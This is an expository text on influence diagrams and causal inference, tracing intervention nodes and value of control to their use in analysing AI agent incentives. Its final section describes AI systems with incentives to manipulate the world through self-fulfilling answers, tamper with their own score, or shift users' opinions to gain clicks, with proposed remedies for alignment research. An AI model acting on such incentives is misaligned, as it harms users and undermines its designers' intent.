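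Two trails connect F to Oil in the drilling diagram. The collider at Drill blocks F → Drill ← Report ← Oil, and the collider at Strike blocks the other. Oil is therefore independent of F and has probability 0.3 whatever the setting of F, even though seeing a well is evidence of oil.

The investor can safely rely on records when a second kind of independence holds, which statisticians call ignorability. If Y is independent of F given X, then Y has the same distribution whether X took its value naturally or someone imposed it. This fails for Strike because observing Drill opens the path through the report. The probability of a strike is 0.632 when Drill takes its value naturally and 0.3 when someone imposes it.

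If the records also covered the reports, and the sites that the drillers left alone, the investor could correct for this. Observing Report blocks the trail again, so Strike is independent of F given Drill and Report. Report is itself independent of F. Averaging over the reports r therefore gives

P(strike | do(drill)) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(strike | drill, r) = 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.3

Pearl's back-door criterion is a graphical test for which variables, like Report here, can be adjusted for to estimate the action's effect on the result. The variables must not be descendants of the action, and together they must block every trail from the action to the result that begins with an arrow into the action.

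The drillers in this example never drilled after a negative report, so the 0.097 isn't in the records. Robins, in a comment printed with Pearl's paper, requires each option to have some chance of occurring in every situation. If the drillers had ignored one negative report in ten, 55.7 per cent of the wells would have struck oil, and the formula would correct that figure to 30 per cent.

Pearl also gives three rules, now known as the do-calculus, for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. His proofs use intervention nodes, or F nodes, which make two of the rules easy to state. We can replace "set Z" with "observe Z" if Y is independent of Z's F node given Z, and we can drop "set Z" if Y is independent of that node. The remaining rule applies d-separation to the diagram after the intervention.

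Sometimes an analyst can use the rules to calculate an effect even when nobody has observed the common cause. Suppose an unknown gene affects both smoking and cancer, and smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. The analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar directly from the records, because the gene doesn't affect tar. The analyst can then estimate the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking, and combine the two to get the effect of smoking on cancer. This calculation is correct only if the arrows left out of the diagram are truly absent. Imbens and Rubin, also commenting on the paper, object that smokers may be more likely to live in polluted cities, which would add tar for another reason.

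Dawid's definition of a causal effect is narrower than Heckerman and Shachter's definition of a cause. In their example of a bet on a fair coin, the bet is a cause of winning but doesn't change the probability of winning, so it has no causal effect in Dawid's sense. The difference shrinks if the diagram includes the coin, because winning depends on the intervention variable F once we know how the coin landed.

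### Two diagrams that fit the same records

When a solver reverses the arrow Oil → Report, the joint distribution stays the same, so no number of records could favour one diagram over the other. The two diagrams make different predictions once Report has an intervention node F, which now stands for a forger who can make the report positive or negative.

| Diagram | Independence | Probability of oil after a forged positive report |
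|---|---|---|
| F → Report ← Oil | Oil is independent of F | 0.3 |
| F → Report → Oil | Oil is independent of F given Report | 0.632 |

If its arrows are read as causes, the second diagram implies that forging a seismic report could put oil in the ground. The calculation was still correct with the arrow reversed because it didn't involve forged reports. To choose between the diagrams, we need to know how seismic reports work or run an experiment in which we forge some and then drill.

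One intervention node doesn't give every arrow a causal meaning. Suppose we add a node for whether the site has a salt dome, a rock structure that can trap oil. The graphs F → Report ← Oil ← Dome and F → Report ← Oil → Dome imply the same independences, so the arrow between Oil and Dome still has no causal meaning. To give it one, we would need another intervention node, on Oil or on Dome. Dawid compares an arrow to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but corresponds to nothing in the house. On this view, the causal content is in the independences that involve F, and reading the arrows one by one is a mistake.

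### Decision nodes have no idle setting

The driller's own diagram has no F because F would be redundant. If F can only be "drill" or "leave", then Drill always equals F, so one node can represent both. A decision node is thus an intervention variable without the idle setting. Heckerman and Shachter use this to translate their diagrams into Pearl's framework, where each variable gets an intervention node that stays idle for a chance variable and can never be idle for a decision.

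A policy is then a rule for setting the intervention variable F based on what is observed through the information arcs. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, accordingly writes the expected utility of an option x as the sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(x)) × U(y).

The idle setting is useful when the data come from people who made their own choices. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, would rather call most causal inference "assisted decision making". In his example, a person with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin, and needs only two distributions for how long the headache will last, one with aspirin and one without. But records of other people's headaches come from the idle setting, and those people may have taken aspirin only when the pain was bad. The person can take the two distributions directly from the records only if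 the headache's duration is independent of F given whether aspirin was taken.

An ordinary influence diagram doesn't show this problem, as in the earlier example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. The augmented graph F → Smoke ← Gene → Cancer does, because Cancer isn't independent of F given Smoke.

### Distributions or functions

Pearl's 1995 paper mostly represents interventions through structural equations with independent random errors, instead of extra nodes. The intervention do(X = x) deletes the equation for X and substitutes x for X in the other equations, an idea that goes back to the econometricians Strotz and Wold in 1960. The resulting distribution is the same truncated factorisation.

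Dawid, in a comment on the paper, strongly preferred the extra nodes. He argued that the effect of an intervention depends only on the conditional distributions, which are far easier to estimate than functions. Pearl granted that the nodes had advantages but kept the functions, partly because he found them more natural for thinking about how data arise, and partly because they can answer questions about the causes of a known effect, such as whether a man's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia. Dawid agreed that distributions aren't enough for that question, but thought that in most sciences nobody could hope to find the right functions.

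An augmented graph can also represent functions. In a functional influence diagram, each chance variable is a deterministic function of its parents, which include an added error node, much as in canonical form. The error nodes do not help predict what an intervention will do, and Dawid shows that they leave all the independences among the original variables and the intervention nodes unchanged.

They also add assumptions that no data can test, as with the two populations of patients earlier. Dawid (2014) returns to the aspirin example in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*. Suppose the logarithm of the headache's duration has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that aspirin lowers its mean by 1. One functional model gives each person a single error, which applies with or without aspirin, so aspirin shortens everyone's headache by the same proportion.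 Another gives each person two errors, one for each choice. If these are uncorrelated, aspirin prolongs the headache for about 24 per cent of people. Both models fit any possible records equally well and lead to the same choice.

### Pearl and Dawid in 2022

The argument resumed almost thirty years later. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) contends that an analyst can't attach F correctly without causal knowledge. In the forged report example, both diagrams fit the records, so we need something besides the records to decide which one to augment. If the plain graph already contains that knowledge, Pearl sees no point in cluttering it with more nodes, which is one reason he dropped them soon after 1993.

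He also thinks people remember which variables "listen to" which others, and doubts that they hold causal knowledge as independences. After 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he says, he can look at a list of four independence statements and still not be sure it is complete. He doesn't have this trouble with a graph, because he knows, for example, that roosters don't cause the sunrise.

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), a reply with the same main title as his 2020 paper, Dawid says he starts with the intervention nodes in place and never adds F to a plain graph. He thinks Pearl also starts with them but leaves them out of the drawing. He finds "listening" an obscure metaphor until someone explains it in more basic terms.

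Pearl and Dawid both think that causal assumptions need judgement and that observational records can't supply them, so the choice between drawing intervention nodes and leaving them implicit is largely practical. If the nodes are drawn, an analyst can attach them to only some variables and avoid making claims about interventions that seem meaningless. Pearl's graphs allow do(X = x) for every variable, including ones that nobody can change. He considers this a strength because he wants to be able to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining anyone moving the moon. Dawid suggests that for such cases the settings of F could be different places, such as cities or hospitals, instead of interventions. If a medical test had the same error rates in every hospital, its result would be independent of F given the patient's true condition.

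Pearl and Dawid still disagree about counterfactuals. Pearl points out that researchers can't use regime indicators alone to determine whether one event was responsible for another or how a particular patient would have fared under a different treatment, or to do much of the analysis of direct and indirect effects. Researchers can answer such questions with functional models, but Dawid thinks these models have ambiguities that nobody can resolve, and the aspirin example supports him. But a court hearing a leukaemia case still has to reach a decision. Balke and Pearl showed in the 1990s that data can put upper and lower bounds on some counterfactual probabilities, although Dawid warned that the bounds would usually be too wide to help.

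### Splitting the node instead

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, take a position between the two approaches. They recast Dawid's diagrams as single-world intervention graphs, which split a variable into two nodes instead of giving it an intervention variable as an extra parent, as Dawid does.

For the investor's order, one half of Drill keeps the arrow from Report and represents what the driller would have chosen. The other half has the fixed value "drill" and the arrow to Strike. Strike becomes Strike(drill), which represents whether there would be a strike if someone imposed drilling.

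Because both halves are in the graph, we can ask how the investor's wells do at the sites a driller would have left alone. These wells strike oil 9.7 per cent of the time and lose 43.9 on average. Plain do-notation can't express this question, because the order replaces the driller's choice. Dawid's 2020 paper makes a similar distinction between the treatment someone intends and the one they get. Richardson and Robins welcome this as a marked advance on his earlier theory.

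Their graphs connect records to interventions by assuming consistency, which means roughly that making people do what they were about to do anyway changes nothing. For example, the probability that a driller would choose to drill and that the well would strike oil is 0.24, with or without the investor's order. Given this assumption, and with every variable labelled by the full intervention, they find their graphs essentially equivalent to Dawid's.

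Richardson and Robins disagree with Pearl about assuming independent errors. Suppose a drug helps patients recover partly by lowering their blood pressure. Independent errors imply that a patient's blood pressure without the drug is independent of whether the same patient would recover with the drug at some given blood pressure. No experiment can check this, because it would have to both give the patient the drug and withhold it. The assumption lets an analyst calculate how many patients would recover if they took the drug but kept the blood pressure they would have had without it, but no randomised trial on these variables could confirm the answer. Richardson and Robins avoid the problem by making assumptions only about what happens together under one intervention, which is why their approach is called "single-world". The structural causal influence models (SCIMs) that researchers now use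 for AI agents do assume independent errors.

### Does the action change only one variable?

So far F has had a single arrow, into the variable it sets. Such an intervention is called atomic, but real actions often aren't atomic. Heckerman and Shachter's gift of stolen money changed a person's happiness directly as well as their wealth, and their 1995 paper has other cases. Suppose a physician secretly gives a patient a drug. If the drug itself works, giving it secretly affects recovery only through the drug. If it works only as a placebo, the secrecy matters too, because the patient doesn't know there is anything to respond to. A small payment for taking the drug probably affects recovery only through the drug, but a patient might spend a large one on better health care.

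Heckerman and Shachter argued that an analyst needs causal knowledge to tell whether an action is atomic. The statisticians Cox and Wermuth raised the same worry about Pearl's paper. They asked whether someone who "sets" a patient's diastolic blood pressure must also set the systolic pressure, and what happens to the biochemistry connected with both.

Pearl replied that do(X = x) is a hypothetical intervention, which by definition leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If every practical way of changing X has side effects, the analyst should model it as several atomic interventions at once. Pearl later gave a similar answer to Hernán and Taubman, who had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because it depends on whether people lose weight by diet or by exercise. For Pearl, do(obesity = x) refers to a minimal change and doesn't depend on the method. That makes the quantity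 well defined, but someone choosing between a diet and an exercise plan needs to know the effect of each.

With an explicit intervention node, the analyst can draw a side effect as a second arrow. For instance, Medequip's facilitator suggested long-term contracts to raise the new device's market share. If customers would sign only in return for a discount, the contracts node needs arrows into both market share and selling price. Without the arrow into selling price, the firm would overestimate the contracts' value.

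## What it is worth to set a variable, 1986 to 2010

Before Medequip offers its customers long-term contracts, it needs to know how much it would benefit if the contracts raised its market share. Decision analysts call this the value of control, the gain in best expected utility from being able to choose a variable's value. It is the counterpart of the value of information.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). With Shachter's algorithm, an analyst could answer such questions easily by altering the diagram and solving it again. James Matheson discussed both values in "Using influence diagrams to value information and control", a paper for the same May 1988 conference as Howard's argument for the word "relevance".

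Consultants came to offer clients the value of information and the value of control together, as McNamee and Celona's facilitators do for Positronics, an instrument maker bidding against one rival. Positronics expects to earn $65,000 from its best bid. If it could learn the rival's bid first, it would expect $95,000, so the information is worth $30,000. If it could instead make the rival bid $800,000, the highest of the three bids it thinks possible, it would bid $700,000 and, on the book's numbers, expect to earn $300,000. Control is therefore worth $235,000. Positronics could not lawfully buy that control, but $235,000 is an upper limit on what any lawful way of pushing up the rival's bid could be worth.

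### Turning a chance node into a decision

In the simplest version of the calculation, the analyst replaces the chance node with a decision node, solves the diagram again and subtracts the old value from the new one. The diagram's value is 38.2 when the driller sees the seismic report before choosing. If Oil becomes a decision, the driller chooses oil, drills and earns 200, so control of the oil is worth 161.8. Learning for certain whether there is oil would be worth only 60 − 38.2 = 21.8, because it would let the driller avoid dry holes but not turn them into producing wells.

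Control can also be worth only slightly more than information. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives the example of a fire alarm that somebody may have tampered with. Knowing before each decision whether there was tampering is worth 1.7 units of utility, and being able to prevent it, perhaps with security guards, is worth 1.9.

Control is rarely perfect in practice. Suppose a treatment would put oil into half of all dry sites, and the driller couldn't tell which. The chance of oil would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, and the driller would drill regardless of the report, earning 105.5 on average. The treatment is worth 67.3, less than half of the 161.8 for perfect control. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, warn against recommending an intervention based on the value of its perfect form, because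 a slightly imperfect one may be worth little. They treat observing a variable and controlling it as two kinds of intervention on a decision problem, and rate the quality of either on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Forcing a value or choosing a rule

Oil has no parents in the driller's diagram, so there is only one way to control it. The report has a parent, so controlling it could mean either forcing it to read positive whatever is in the rock or choosing a rule for how the reading depends on the oil. Shachter and Heckerman call the gain from forcing the best value the "value of do", after Pearl's notation, and keep "value of control" for the gain from choosing the best rule. Their chapter on the subject first appeared in 2010, in a volume in Pearl's honour.

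A rule here is a value of the mapping variable Report(Oil), which specifies the reading for each state of the rock. The four possible rules compare as follows if the driller knows which one is in force.

| Rule for the report | Expected utility | Change from 38.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 11 | −27.2 |
| Always negative | 11 | −27.2 |
| Positive exactly when there is oil | 60 | +21.8 |
| Positive exactly when there is no oil | 60 | +21.8 |

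Forcing the report to read positive destroys the information in it. The driller must then choose without it and loses the 27.2 that the report was worth. A driller who didn't know about the forgery would do no better, because drilling after every positive report now means drilling everywhere, which also earns 11. A perfect report gains 21.8, the same as clairvoyance about the oil, and so does a report that the driller knows is always wrong.

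In Shachter and Heckerman's example, a firm sees a forecast of demand before it decides how much stock to hold. The firm learns nothing about real demand from a forecast fixed at "highest demand", so Shachter and Heckerman put the value of do at zero. Strictly, the value is negative whenever the original forecast was useful, but zero is correct if the firm can refuse the intervention. They value control of the forecast as highly as clairvoyance about demand, provided the forecast has at least as many possible values as demand has. A forecast with only two values couldn't distinguish ten levels of demand.

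The fire alarm example shows the same loss. In the original problem, smoke is evidence of fire and the value is −22.6. If the decision maker controls the smoke without seeing whether there is a fire, the value falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer helps to detect fire. If the decision maker sees whether there is a fire before setting the smoke, the value rises to −2.0. The textbook's general rule is that control never has negative value when the new decision inherits all the parents of the variable it replaces, since the decision maker then knows everything that used to determine that variable.

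Finding the best rule can take much more computation than finding the best value. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Sometimes the analyst can choose the best value separately for each state of the parents, which takes only eight comparisons. This does not work for the driller's report, because a positive reading at sites with oil is useful only if the reading at dry sites is different.

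### The price of a forged report

To illustrate with the driller's numbers, suppose a solver reverses the arrow from Oil to Report, and someone reads the new arrow as a cause and asks what it would be worth to force a positive report.

Report has no parents in the reversed diagram, so the analyst makes it a decision and sets it to "positive", which represents forging the report. The table for Oil then gives a 0.632 chance of oil. At that chance, drilling has an expected payoff of 100.5, so the forgery appears to be worth 62.3. But forging the report doesn't change the chance of oil, which is still 0.3. Drilling therefore has an expected payoff of only 11, and the forgery lowers the driller's expected payoff by 27.2.

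The two diagrams have the same joint distribution and the same best policy, but the value of one intervention differs by 89.5 between them. Probabilities and utilities are enough to solve the driller's original problem, but not to determine the value of setting a variable.

The 1994 paper *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa 2013) reworks an example of Matheson's about sending a landing craft to Mars or Venus. The probability of success is 0.6 at either planet. Success is worth 50 at Mars and 100 at Venus, while failure is worth 10 at Mars and −10 at Venus. Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56. Guaranteeing success would raise this to 100, so control over the landing's success is worth 44.

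Ezawa computes the 44 by entering each outcome as if it were an observation, solving the diagram, and taking the best result. This works when success is a single variable with no uncertain causes. Ezawa then splits success into two variables, a landing on Mars and a landing on Venus, which tend to succeed or fail together. If a Mars landing would succeed, a Venus landing would succeed with probability 0.923. The method now gives 35.57 as the value of controlling the Mars landing, because entering a Mars success as an observation makes success on Venus much more likely, and the best decision is then to send the craft to Venus.

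That figure is hard to defend. Suppose engineers guarantee a safe landing on Mars by finding a smoother site. Going to Mars would then be worth 50, which is less than the 56 expected from Venus, and the smoother site doesn't make a Venus landing any safer. Venus remains the better choice, so control of the Mars landing is worth nothing. A better craft might help at both planets, but then the engineers would be controlling the craft, which needs its own node in the diagram.

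The 2023 paper *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* makes the same point with a different measure. In its example, the number of people wearing shorts is statistically related to sales, but changing what people wear does not affect sales. Advertising does affect sales, and setting its level reduces the uncertainty about them from about 1.41 bits to 1 bit.

### Good news and good actions

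In their chapter, Shachter and Heckerman use the name "value of revelation" for the quantity that Ezawa computed. It is the gain from observing that a variable has taken its most desirable value. Howard had suggested it as a way to avoid imagining implausible interventions. For example, we can ask how much better off a driller would be on finding oil in the rock without imagining a wizard who puts it there. The decisions must not be able to affect the variable, because otherwise it would have to be observed before the choices that affect it.

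For the driller, the three measures come out like this.

| | Oil | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Value of revelation | 161.8 | 62.3 |
| Value of do | 161.8 | −27.2 |
| Value of control | 161.8 | 21.8 |

The three values are always equal for a variable with no parents in a causal diagram, such as Oil. For the report, the value of revelation is the value of getting a genuinely favorable one, which is the amount the reversed diagram wrongly assigned to a forgery.

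Income tax shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a worker will earn 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lose the job and earn nothing, and the tax on the salary is 30. Average income after tax is 63. Abolishing the tax would raise this average to 90, but learning that no tax is due would lower it to 0, because the worker must have lost the job. Shachter and Heckerman point out that this difference depends on not knowing the income. Someone who already knew the income would learn nothing more about it from the tax bill.

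They show that the measures also agree for a variable with parents if it d-separates those parents from the utilities. In their example, exposure to a disease affects health only through infection. Preventing infection is worth as much as learning that there is none, because exposure does not otherwise affect health. It is also worth as much as choosing how infection depends on exposure, since no infection is best whatever the exposure.

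Medequip's market share probably doesn't meet this condition. In another of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, product quality raises profit both through sales and in other ways. High sales that arise without intervention are evidence of high quality, so they are associated with higher profits than the same sales produced by an intervention. The value of revelation could therefore be a poor guide to what Medequip should pay for its contracts.

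### What the diagram must contain

Shachter and Heckerman relate these calculations to Pearl's causal models by giving each uncertain variable x an intervention variable, do(x). The parents of x together with do(x) must be a cause of x under their 1995 definition.

To calculate the value of controlling a variable that has parents, they extend Pearl's model with one more intervention, on the mapping variable. While do(x) cuts x off from its parents, the extra intervention keeps the parents and changes how x responds to them. The analyst solves the diagram twice, first with every intervention idle and then with the relevant one at its best setting. Replacing a chance node with a decision node is shorthand for this comparison, but is safe only if the diagram is causal in the required sense.

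The original problem may have too few decisions to establish that a diagram is causal. With Drill as the only decision, even the driller's reversed diagram passes Shachter and Heckerman's test. It fails once an intervention is added on each of the two variables. Pumping oil into the rock would change the seismic reading, but the reversed diagram has no path from that intervention to Report. Everitt and colleagues note that, in general, this kind of diagram constrains causal relationships only downstream of its decisions, and becomes fully causal when every node has its own decision.

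The intervention must also have no side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The value of control for Wealth assumes that the wish has an arrow only to Wealth, but in the story it also has one to the family's safety. A software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones has the same structure. Matheson and Matheson call an intervention without side effects pure, and say that this idealization let them correct the earlier calculation of the value of control.

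A causal diagram can show, without any numbers, that some variables aren't worth controlling. According to Everitt and colleagues, Shachter's 1986 paper already had one test: controlling a variable can have positive value only if a path of arrows leads from it to a utility node. They sharpened this for problems with one decision by first deleting the information arcs from nonrequisite observations. Suppose a driller already knows whether there is oil. The path from Report through Drill to Utility passes the older test, but the report is nonrequisite, and deleting its arrow to Drill leaves no path to Utility, so controlling the report is worthless to this driller. In the reversed diagram, a path would still run from Report through Oil to Utility, so this test also needs arrows that point from cause to effect.

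A variable can have a high value of control even if the decision maker has no way to control it. The driller would pay up to 161.8 for there to be oil in the rock, but neither drilling nor leaving puts any there. For this reason, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes what an agent would like to control from what it has an incentive to control.

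## Diagrams used to predict AI agents, 2019 to 2021

A driller solves an influence diagram to decide whether to drill. A rival who knows the driller's payoffs and information sources could solve the same diagram to predict what the driller will do. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and at the University of Oxford developed this second use to predict how machine learning systems behave. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that they "invert the perspective" of traditional influence diagrams.

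In their diagrams, the decision node represents the system's output, the information arcs show its inputs, and the utility node represents the objective that developers train it to maximise. The researchers could make predictions without knowing how the system works inside, but they had to assume that training had produced an optimal or near-optimal policy. Because developers usually don't know the exact probabilities, the researchers looked for predictions that follow from the arrows alone.

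### Forerunners in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists had already used influence diagrams to model how people work out what others know and want. Jern and Kemp (2011), in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, tested the idea with a simple game. A machine displays two of three possible shapes, and a player adds a shape, scoring points for each of the machine's shapes that differs from it. A card hides both, one or neither of the machine's shapes from the player. Fifteen students saw ten rounds of somebody's play without seeing the card, and judged how likely each card was to have been used.

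The diagram of the game has an information arc from each shape the player can see, so inferring the card means inferring which arcs are present. A player who sees both of the machine's shapes always makes all three shapes differ, a player who sees one does so half the time, and a player who sees neither does so a third of the time. If all three shapes differ in the first round, the chance that the player saw both rises from 1/3 to 6/11 by Bayes' rule. Calculations like this one, which assume that players choose as well as they can, had a correlation of 0.95 with the students' judgements. The correlation was 0.86 for a Bayesian network without that assumption, which can't be used to distinguish the cards after one round.

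Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, used influence diagrams to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. If deleting nodes from the diagram and solving it again changes the best policy, the person intended the outcomes at those nodes. For example, someone might divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Diverting the trolley would still be the best policy without the nodes for the one person, so that person's death is a side effect. But there would be no reason to divert it without the nodes for the five, so saving them is intended.

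### The 2019 paper and its correction

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applied the predictive approach to AI and gave new names to two familiar quantities. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable with positive value of information, and an intervention incentive on a variable with positive value of control. An analyst computes the value of information to decide whether to buy a report, but a developer can use it to identify which facts a system may try to infer. For instance, a system that recommends calorie intake from a step count has an observation incentive for the user's physical activity, which it can't observe directly but can partly infer.

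One example is a system that answers questions and receives a reward when it is right. People act on its answers, so the answers affect the world. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy, making the prediction correct. The diagram has a path from Answer through World to Reward, and the system has an intervention incentive on the state of the world.

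The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed tossing a coin after each question as a remedy. If it lands heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, which removes the arrow into Reward. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from Answer to World, and a machine later checks the answer and gives the reward. The system can therefore never gain by changing the world.

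This example also shows a weakness in the 2019 definition. On tails the system still has an intervention incentive on the world, because it would gain from making events match its answer, even though it has no way to do so. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the definitions generally included things an agent can't bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even with a broken altimeter.

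The broader definition was useful because, as Everitt and colleagues had noted in 2019, a diagram only approximates reality, so an agent may find a route to a variable that its designers thought was out of reach. People have made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing a particular sequence of moves, and a game-playing agent could in principle do the same to change its own score. But a developer needs a narrower definition to predict what an agent will do with the options in the diagram. Carey and colleagues supplied two, and in 2021 Everitt and colleagues combined these with the earlier results.

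### Diagrams in which every arrow is causal

In the sense used since 2019, a causal influence diagram is an influence diagram whose arrows all reflect the causal structure of the environment, so intervening on a variable can change only its descendants. The driller's original diagram meets this definition, but the reversed diagram, with an arrow from Report to Oil, does not, even though it met Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 definition.

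The graph alone doesn't say what would have happened under the same circumstances if one variable had been different. For that, Carey and colleagues introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which builds on Dawid's functional influence diagrams. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram
- a noise term for each node, representing everything the diagram leaves out
- a function for each node except the decisions, giving its value from its parents and its noise term
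- a probability distribution for the noise terms, which are independent of one another

In the driller example, Oil equals its noise term, which is "oil" with probability 0.3. The noise term for Report is "accurate" with probability 0.8 and "misleading" otherwise. An accurate report matches Oil and a misleading one gives the opposite, which reproduces the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Utility is a function of Oil and Drill. Drill has no function yet, because the model doesn't specify how the driller reacts to the report.

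A policy π supplies the decision's missing function, and the decision's noise term allows the policy to randomize. Every variable now has a function, so the SCIM is an ordinary structural causal model of the kind Pearl uses, and his definition of an intervention applies to it. For example, a driller's policy might be to drill only after a positive report. At a site with oil and an accurate reading, the report is positive and the driller drills. If an intervention sets Oil to "none" and the noise terms stay the same, the report is negative and the driller leaves.

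### Response incentives

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would react to some intervention on it. In symbols, let D(ε) be the decision when the noise terms have the values ε, and let Dₓ(ε) be the decision with the same noise terms after do(X = x). A policy responds to X if

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε

and X has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it. The driller's only optimal policy responds to Oil, as we have just seen, so Oil has a response incentive although the driller never observes it directly. If even one optimal policy ignored a variable, the objective would give no reason to react to it, though a particular system still might.

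To test for response incentives on a graph with one decision, we form the minimal reduction by deleting the information arcs from nonrequisite observations. Some choice of functions and probabilities produces a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path still leads from X to the decision. Oil meets this condition because a path runs from it through Report to Drill. If the driller can also see the oil, Report does not meet the condition, because the minimal reduction deletes its arc to Drill.

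Designers may want a response incentive. One on a shutdown button, for example, means that an optimal system reacts to the button.

### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the decision's effect on utility through that variable matters under every optimal policy. Let X(d) be the value X would take if the decision were d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is an observation k with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

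E[U(X(d)) | k] ≠ E[U | k]

This is the 2020 wording. The 2021 definition leaves the choice of d implicit.

For example, in the diagram with the Strike node, utility depends on both Strike and Drill, since drilling costs 70 whether or not there is a strike. After a positive report, the driller drills and expects 100.5. If the driller still paid for the well but Strike took the value it would have had without drilling, the payoff would be −70. Because these payoffs differ, the driller has an instrumental control incentive on Strike. The driller has no such incentive on Oil because the decision does not affect it, even though control of the oil would be worth 161.8.

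The graphical test is simpler than the one for response incentives. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, not that the agent gains from its influence on X. In the trolley problem, the person who diverts the trolley has an instrumental control incentive on the death of the one person on the other track, because that death lowers utility, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test classifies it as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later defined intention for SCIMs in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. That definition has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, so the graph alone is not enough to distinguish intended effects from unintended ones.

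### The grade predictor

In the first of the 2021 paper's two examples, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. It wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which school a student attends, and that gender has no effect on school or grades. The diagram has these arrows:

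- Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy
- High school → Predicted grade
- Gender → Predicted grade
- Predicted grade → Accuracy

High school passes the test for a response incentive because it is evidence about the grade and the minimal reduction keeps its arrow to the prediction. Race also passes, through its effect on High school, although it is not an input to the model. Gender is an input but fails the test, because it is d-separated from accuracy and the minimal reduction drops its arrow. Education and Grade fail because no path leads from them to the prediction. Nothing in the diagram except accuracy passes the test for an instrumental control incentive, because the prediction affects nothing else.

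These results apply to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair about race, for example, if it would have been the same had the person's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair about an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. In this example, that can happen for race but not for gender. A badly trained model could still be unfair about gender, because it sees gender and might use it.

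Their remedy is to withhold the high school from the model, which removes the only path from Race to the prediction. In this small example, that leaves the model with only gender, which doesn't help it predict, so the best it can do is make the same prediction for everyone. Race also gains a value of information that it didn't have before. If the university later added an input that correlated with race, the model could use it to improve its predictions.

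Whether the original model is unfair also depends on the definition. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues compared two imaginary universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One tries to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other secretly tries to change the balance of men and women. Both can have a response incentive on gender, but only the second can have an observation incentive for it. Carey and colleagues suggest that the two tests could be combined, so that a system counts as having an incentive to be unfair only if it has both incentives. By that standard, the grade predictor is not unfair about race, because race doesn't help it predict the grade once it has the school.

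### The content recommender

The other example is an algorithm that selects posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the algorithm to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that such systems could make people more predictable.

The algorithm receives a model of the user's opinions, and this model depends on the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's later opinions, labelled "influenced user opinions" in the diagram. Clicks depend on the posts and these later opinions.

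The original opinions and the model of them both pass the test for a response incentive, which is what the designers want. Neither has an instrumental control incentive, because the posts can't change what the user thought beforehand. Influenced opinions pass the test for one, because they lie on the path from Posts to Clicks.

Some made-up numbers show what this means. Suppose neutral posts leave a user calm and political posts make the user agitated, with these chances of a click on each post:

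| Posts | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Political | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The algorithm gets 0.3 clicks per post by showing neutral posts and 0.5 by showing political ones, so it shows political ones. If it showed political posts but the user stayed calm, it would get only 0.2. The algorithm therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model makes the predictions from the user's original opinions. The posts can still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. With the numbers above, the algorithm would compare 0.3 with 0.2 and show neutral posts.

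This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, which designers might achieve by training the prediction model on posts shown one at a time. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that if two variables move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other. Removing one incentive from the diagram may therefore leave the behaviour unchanged.

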